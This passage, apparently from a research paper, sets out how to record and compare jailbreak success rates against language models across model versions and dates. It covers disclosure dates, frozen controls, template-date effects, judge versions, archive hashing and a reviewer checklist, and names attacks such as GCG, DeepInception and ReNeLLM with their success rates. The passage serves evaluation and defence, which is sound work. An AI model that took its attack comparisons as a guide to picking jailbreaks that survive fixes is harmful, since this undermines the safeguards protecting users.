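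Durability is therefore a reasonable part of an attack's quality, but researchers should measure it after disclosure and report it separately from the gain on the earlier model. They may not need to wait a year. Peng and colleagues trained filters on one example of each attack. A researcher could do the same with the old and new attacks and compare how far each one's ASR falls. This would give the defender equal knowledge of both attacks, but it would measure resistance to only one kind of fix.

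## Recording and publishing dated results

To measure how much of a new jailbreak's lead comes from the test date, a researcher needs results from an earlier version of the model, and often has to take them from an older paper. A paper that gives only a model family and a percentage is of little use for this.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, measured how much such scores change from one generation of a model to the next. Their audit, published at the ICML conference, covers twelve open-weight chat models, three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, bias and safety, with three prompt wordings. Scores moved by 8.0 points on average, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone, and nearly half of the changes were declines. The largest decline was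 in Qwen's truthfulness score, which fell from 51.3% to 24.7%, so a copied result labelled only "Qwen" could be wrong by more than 25 points.

None of the five benchmarks tests jailbreaks, and four are modified versions of the originals. Some generations also differ in size, though the average change was almost as large (7.7 points) when the size stayed the same. An exact version name would be enough to prevent this kind of confusion for open-weight models like these, but results for a served model also need a test date.

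### What to record

No published protocol seems to be designed for dated comparisons between jailbreaks. A workable one can start from the procedure for repeated tests (fixed requests, code, judge and attempt budget, same-day direct requests, a frozen control and stored responses) and add four steps:

1. Before testing, write down when each attack was first reported to the vendor and when it first became public. Give a range if the exact date is uncertain.
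2. With every response, save the model identifier requested, the identifier returned, the host and the time.
3. Save the judge's verdict on each request.
4. Publish the record alongside the results, and write "unknown" where a date or version is missing.

Even for open-weight models, results can depend on the host. *JailbreakBench* found that, for some models, ASR differed by up to 3 percentage points between running them locally and querying them through Together AI.

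The following record is invented, including the model, the attacks and all the figures.

| Field | Sample entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target | examplemodel-2026-03-10, through the developer's own API; same identifier returned with every response |
| Querying dates | 9 June 2026, 09:00 UTC, to 11 June 2026, 17:00 UTC |
| Settings | Temperature 0, no system prompt, at most 1,024 tokens per response |
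| Old attack | Reported to the developer 12 February 2025, public 1 March 2025 |
| New attack | Reported to the developer 15 June 2026, public 14 July 2026 |
| Code | Old attack: official code, archived version 1.2, unmodified. New attack: archived version 1.0 |
| Requests | 200, of which 50 are unpublished |
| Attempt budget | Up to 20 queries to the target per request, for both attacks |
| Judge | Open-weight judge, version 2, run locally; agreed with human labels on 186 of 200 responses |
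| ASR on the target | New attack 71%; old attack 34% re-optimised, 6% replayed; direct requests 2% |
| Frozen control | Open-weight model, file hash recorded, prompt date fixed at 1 June 2026 |
| ASR on the control | New attack 78%; old attack 75% re-optimised (published score 76%); direct requests 5% |
| Same-day repeat | Old attack re-optimised twice on 11 June; 18 of 200 requests switched, so chance differences of about ±4 points |
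| Archive | All prompts, responses and verdicts in restricted storage; hash of the archive published |

The new attack leads by 37 points on the served model but by only 3 on the control. On the control, the old attack nearly matches its published score, so faulty code or a stricter judge probably doesn't explain its weaker result on the served model. If the researchers had only replayed the old prompts, they would have reported a 65-point lead.

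The record also gives the attacks' ages. At the time of the test, the developer had known about the old attack for almost 16 months and had not yet heard of the new one. The researchers would also need to record results for both attacks on a snapshot from early 2025 to find out how much of the 37-point lead is recent.

Much of this takes only the time needed to write it down. In the example, the direct requests add 200 queries, while each search may need 4,000. The control and the same-day repeat take more work because they require running whole searches again, although the control can run on the researchers' own hardware. A team that can't do the repeat for every request could do it for a random sample and report the wider margin.

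### Details that are easy to lose

Researchers often save the model name they requested but not the one the provider returned. Facchini (2026) ran into this problem in *Auditing a Moving Target*, a study of bias in investment decisions. Over 13 months, Facchini repeatedly asked models from five providers whether to fund startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. A year later, only one of the original four models, the pinned snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name. Its overall pattern of bias had changed ($p = 0.005$ for nine effects tested together), although none of the nine changes was clear by itself in the stricter analysis.

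The 2025 test had not logged which model answered. OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back that far, so the saved test code was the only evidence of which model had been used. However, Facchini had kept the complete prompts from both years, and they were byte-for-byte identical, which ruled out a change in the prompts as the cause.

Many models come with a *chat template*, code that formats the user's message before the model reads it, and some templates insert today's date. An open-weight model used as a frozen control may therefore receive slightly different input each day, even if its files and the researcher's prompts stay the same.

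Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested 786 stored jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B with the template's date set to 26 April 2026. Rerunning them with that date reproduced all 786 responses exactly. With eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, only 68% to 85% of the prompts succeeded. Someone testing a served model could easily mistake a drop like that for the effect of a patch.

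The effect also varied between attacks. Depending on the date, DeepInception kept 58% to 93% of its successes, while another attack, ReNeLLM, kept 81% to 93%. On some dates, the control could therefore show one attack weakening much more than another, just as a targeted fix would.

These figures probably overstate the effect on a normal ASR. The researchers tested only prompts that had already succeeded, so changing the date could only turn successes into failures. For harmless requests not selected this way, no date in the same range significantly changed any model's refusal rate. Evaluators can still easily control for the date by setting it to a fixed value in the template and reporting that value. None of the eleven evaluation toolkits that Zahran and colleagues checked does this by default.

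In addition to the judge's name and version, Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording its instructions, how its scores become verdicts, and how the researchers chose which response to judge when an attack produced several. They also suggest judging the same responses twice, and again after harmless changes such as different formatting, to see whether the verdicts change.

Finally, researchers should keep the result for each request, not just the totals. Fan and colleagues saved only the number of correct answers per test, so nobody can compare their models question by question. They have since changed their software to save individual results, but that doesn't recover the old ones. If jailbreak researchers keep only totals, nobody can run the paired bootstrap on their data, because it needs each request's result in all four cells.

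### What existing proposals leave out

*JailbreakBench* is the closest thing to a public archive for jailbreak comparisons. For each submitted attack, it stores the prompts, responses, verdicts, attack settings and number of queries. It automatically adds the evaluation date to leaderboard entries. It uses an open-weight model as its judge, partly because GPT-4's provider could change that model.

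With this archive, a researcher can replay an old attack exactly. But the stored prompts can't show how well the attack would do after a fresh search, and the metadata doesn't include the date vendors first learned of it. The benchmark's makers shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publication, but the paper doesn't give the date. Without it, researchers can't use GCG's later drop in success on GPT models to estimate reliably how long a fix took. The paper describes regular retesting of closed models only as a plan.

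*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* has numbered versions and sends each request both directly and with an attack. However, it is designed to compare models rather than attacks, and it doesn't disclose which attacks it used, so nobody can look up how a particular baseline did. Version 1.1 is due to change the attacks, the choice of models and the judging, so a difference in results between the two versions would reflect those changes as well as changes in the models. Scoring some of the same responses under both versions would isolate the effect of the judging, and rerunning the version 1.0 attacks would help separate the effects of the other changes.

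Venugopal and colleagues, who tracked GPT models on materials-science tasks, advise researchers to report exact version strings and evaluation dates. They also suggest that their field develop a standard way to document drift in model behavior. Their advice covers the target model well, but a jailbreak comparison also needs each attack's date, code and attempt budget.

Facchini also asks how long a result remains valid. The answer, which Facchini calls *evidence anchoring*, depends on whether the result describes one model or a class of models, and on who can change the model. Evidence about a single served model expires when the provider changes that model, and the user may not notice the change. Facchini therefore recommends logging the model version with every response and repeating an audit after a change, such as a redirect to a new model, instead of at fixed intervals. Fan and colleagues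 likewise tie retesting to new releases, since their data don't support a specific interval in months.

Facchini also suggests testing a whole class of models, because a result that holds across the class should still hold if any one of them is replaced. In the investment study, models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs, though by varying amounts. A jailbreak's lead over other jailbreaks is less dependable. AIM, for example, became much less effective after the GPT-3.5 update. A claim that one attack is generally better therefore needs tests on several model versions and on models from several developers.

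After a provider replaces a model, an old result no longer shows the attack's current score, but it is still useful as history. "The old attack scored 34% on this snapshot in June 2026" remains true, and later comparisons need that record.

All of these proposals concern what testers should do. Abraham and Bucknall, who surveyed what providers disclose about silent updates, propose three triggers that would require providers to act:

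- **Capability trigger:** a model's abilities or its refusals on a fixed safety test change substantially, or it gains a dangerous new capability. The provider must repeat its full safety evaluation.
- **Drift trigger:** the model's responses to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold. The provider must update its documentation.
- **Component trigger:** the provider changes a part of the system around the model, such as a filter, the system prompt or the routing. It must log the change publicly within a fixed period.

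The component trigger would help most with dating jailbreak fixes. A filter that blocks one attack may leave ordinary responses unchanged and so not activate the other two triggers, but the provider would still have to log it. Retraining the model against a single attack could activate none of the three, because the list of components doesn't include the weights. The proposed thresholds are only illustrations, and the proposal doesn't require the provider to say which attack a change was meant to stop.

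### Protecting the prompts and the test

Publishing a complete archive could give working jailbreaks to people who would misuse them. *JailbreakBench* published its prompts anyway, arguing that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines could supply most of the harmful information, and that developers could train their models on the prompts. This argument is reasonable for prompts that have circulated for months, but weaker for a new attack that still works.

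The alternative is controlled access. MLCommons publishes overall results but shares the prompts, templates and attack code only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Most readers therefore have to trust the reviewers, but withholding the material helps measurement because developers can't patch against prompts they haven't seen.

If access to the archive is controlled, the researcher can print its hash, a short code computed from the files, in the paper. A reviewer who later receives the archive can recompute the hash and confirm that the files haven't changed. The hash can't prove that the prompts worked or that the researcher sent them on the stated dates. If the researcher hashes a short prompt separately, someone could guess the prompt and check the guess against the hash. Hashing the whole archive together with a long random string prevents this.

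Vendors may also tune their models to a public list of requests, which could make a model look more resistant than it is. Keeping some requests unpublished, like the 50 in the sample record, helps detect this. Fifty requests give only a rough check, though, because the 95% margin of error at an ASR of 70% is about ±13 points.

A provider can also see unpublished requests when they are sent through its own API. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving private ones to qualified outsiders, but they expect this only to reduce tuning, not eliminate it. It makes sense for repeated jailbreak tests to replace some requests each round and keep a common set in every round, so that results from different dates remain comparable.

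### What providers could add

Providers could remove much of the remaining uncertainty with fairly little effort. The simplest step is to publish a history of which snapshot each alias pointed to, and when. According to Facchini, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October 2026. It announced the change in its changelog but not in the model's responses, so researchers who didn't read the changelog could have tested the wrong model without knowing.

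Changes to filters need dates as well. Facchini gives the example of Fable 5, which Anthropic brought back on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. Jailbreak results for "Fable 5" from before and after that date therefore describe different systems, and readers can tell them apart if a paper gives its test dates. Ideally, every response would include a version number for the filter as well as the model.

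Content hashes like Replicate's would make such identifiers easier to verify. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without revealing the weights, but outsiders would still need a way to check that the served system matches it.

Access to retired snapshots would help even more. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027. Researchers who expect to use that snapshot as the earlier model in a comparison have until then to run their attacks on it. OpenAI's stated policy is to give six months' notice for such models, with exceptions for safety or compliance, but it gave only three months for this one.

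Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't include access for researchers, though preserving the weights makes access possible. A provider that doesn't want to make an old snapshot available again could run a researcher's prompts on it and return the responses. It would also need to restore the old filters and system prompt, or disclose that it hadn't.

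Terms of service may prevent some of this testing. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions that could cover benchmarking at six of the nine providers they studied. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which may not apply to an academic jailbreak study. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. That dispute was between competitors, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university team.

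Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. In a jailbreak study, that notice could also be the first private disclosure of the attack, so researchers should record its date. If the law required notice before testing, the provider could start working on a fix during the tests. Notifying the provider afterwards would be better for measurement but would leave users exposed for longer. Until a safe harbour exists, researchers should check the provider's terms and get any permission in writing.

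### A reviewer's checklist

A paper with gaps in its record can still report that its new attack scored higher in its own test. The table lists the claims it can no longer make. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in language-model security research, points out that a model's API and web interface may differ in moderation and system prompts, so the first item includes the means of access.

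| Missing item | Conclusion the paper can't support |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, host and means of access | Both attacks faced the same system |
| Start and end dates of querying | The test came before or after a particular fix |
| Disclosure dates for both attacks | The vendor had equal time to respond to each attack |
| Whether the old attack was replayed or re-optimised | The old attack has stopped working, and not just its old prompts |
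| Attack code version | The baseline is a faithful copy of the published attack |
| Judge version and instructions | A difference from an older paper's ASR reflects the model or the attack |
| Attempt budget for each attack | The new attack is stronger for the same number of tries |
| Same-day direct requests | The attack caused the harmful answers, which the model would otherwise have refused |
| Frozen control, with any template date fixed | A fall in the old attack's ASR came from the served model |
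| Stored responses and per-request verdicts | The ranking would hold under another judge |
| Results for both attacks on an earlier snapshot | The new attack already led before the vendor had time to respond to the old one |
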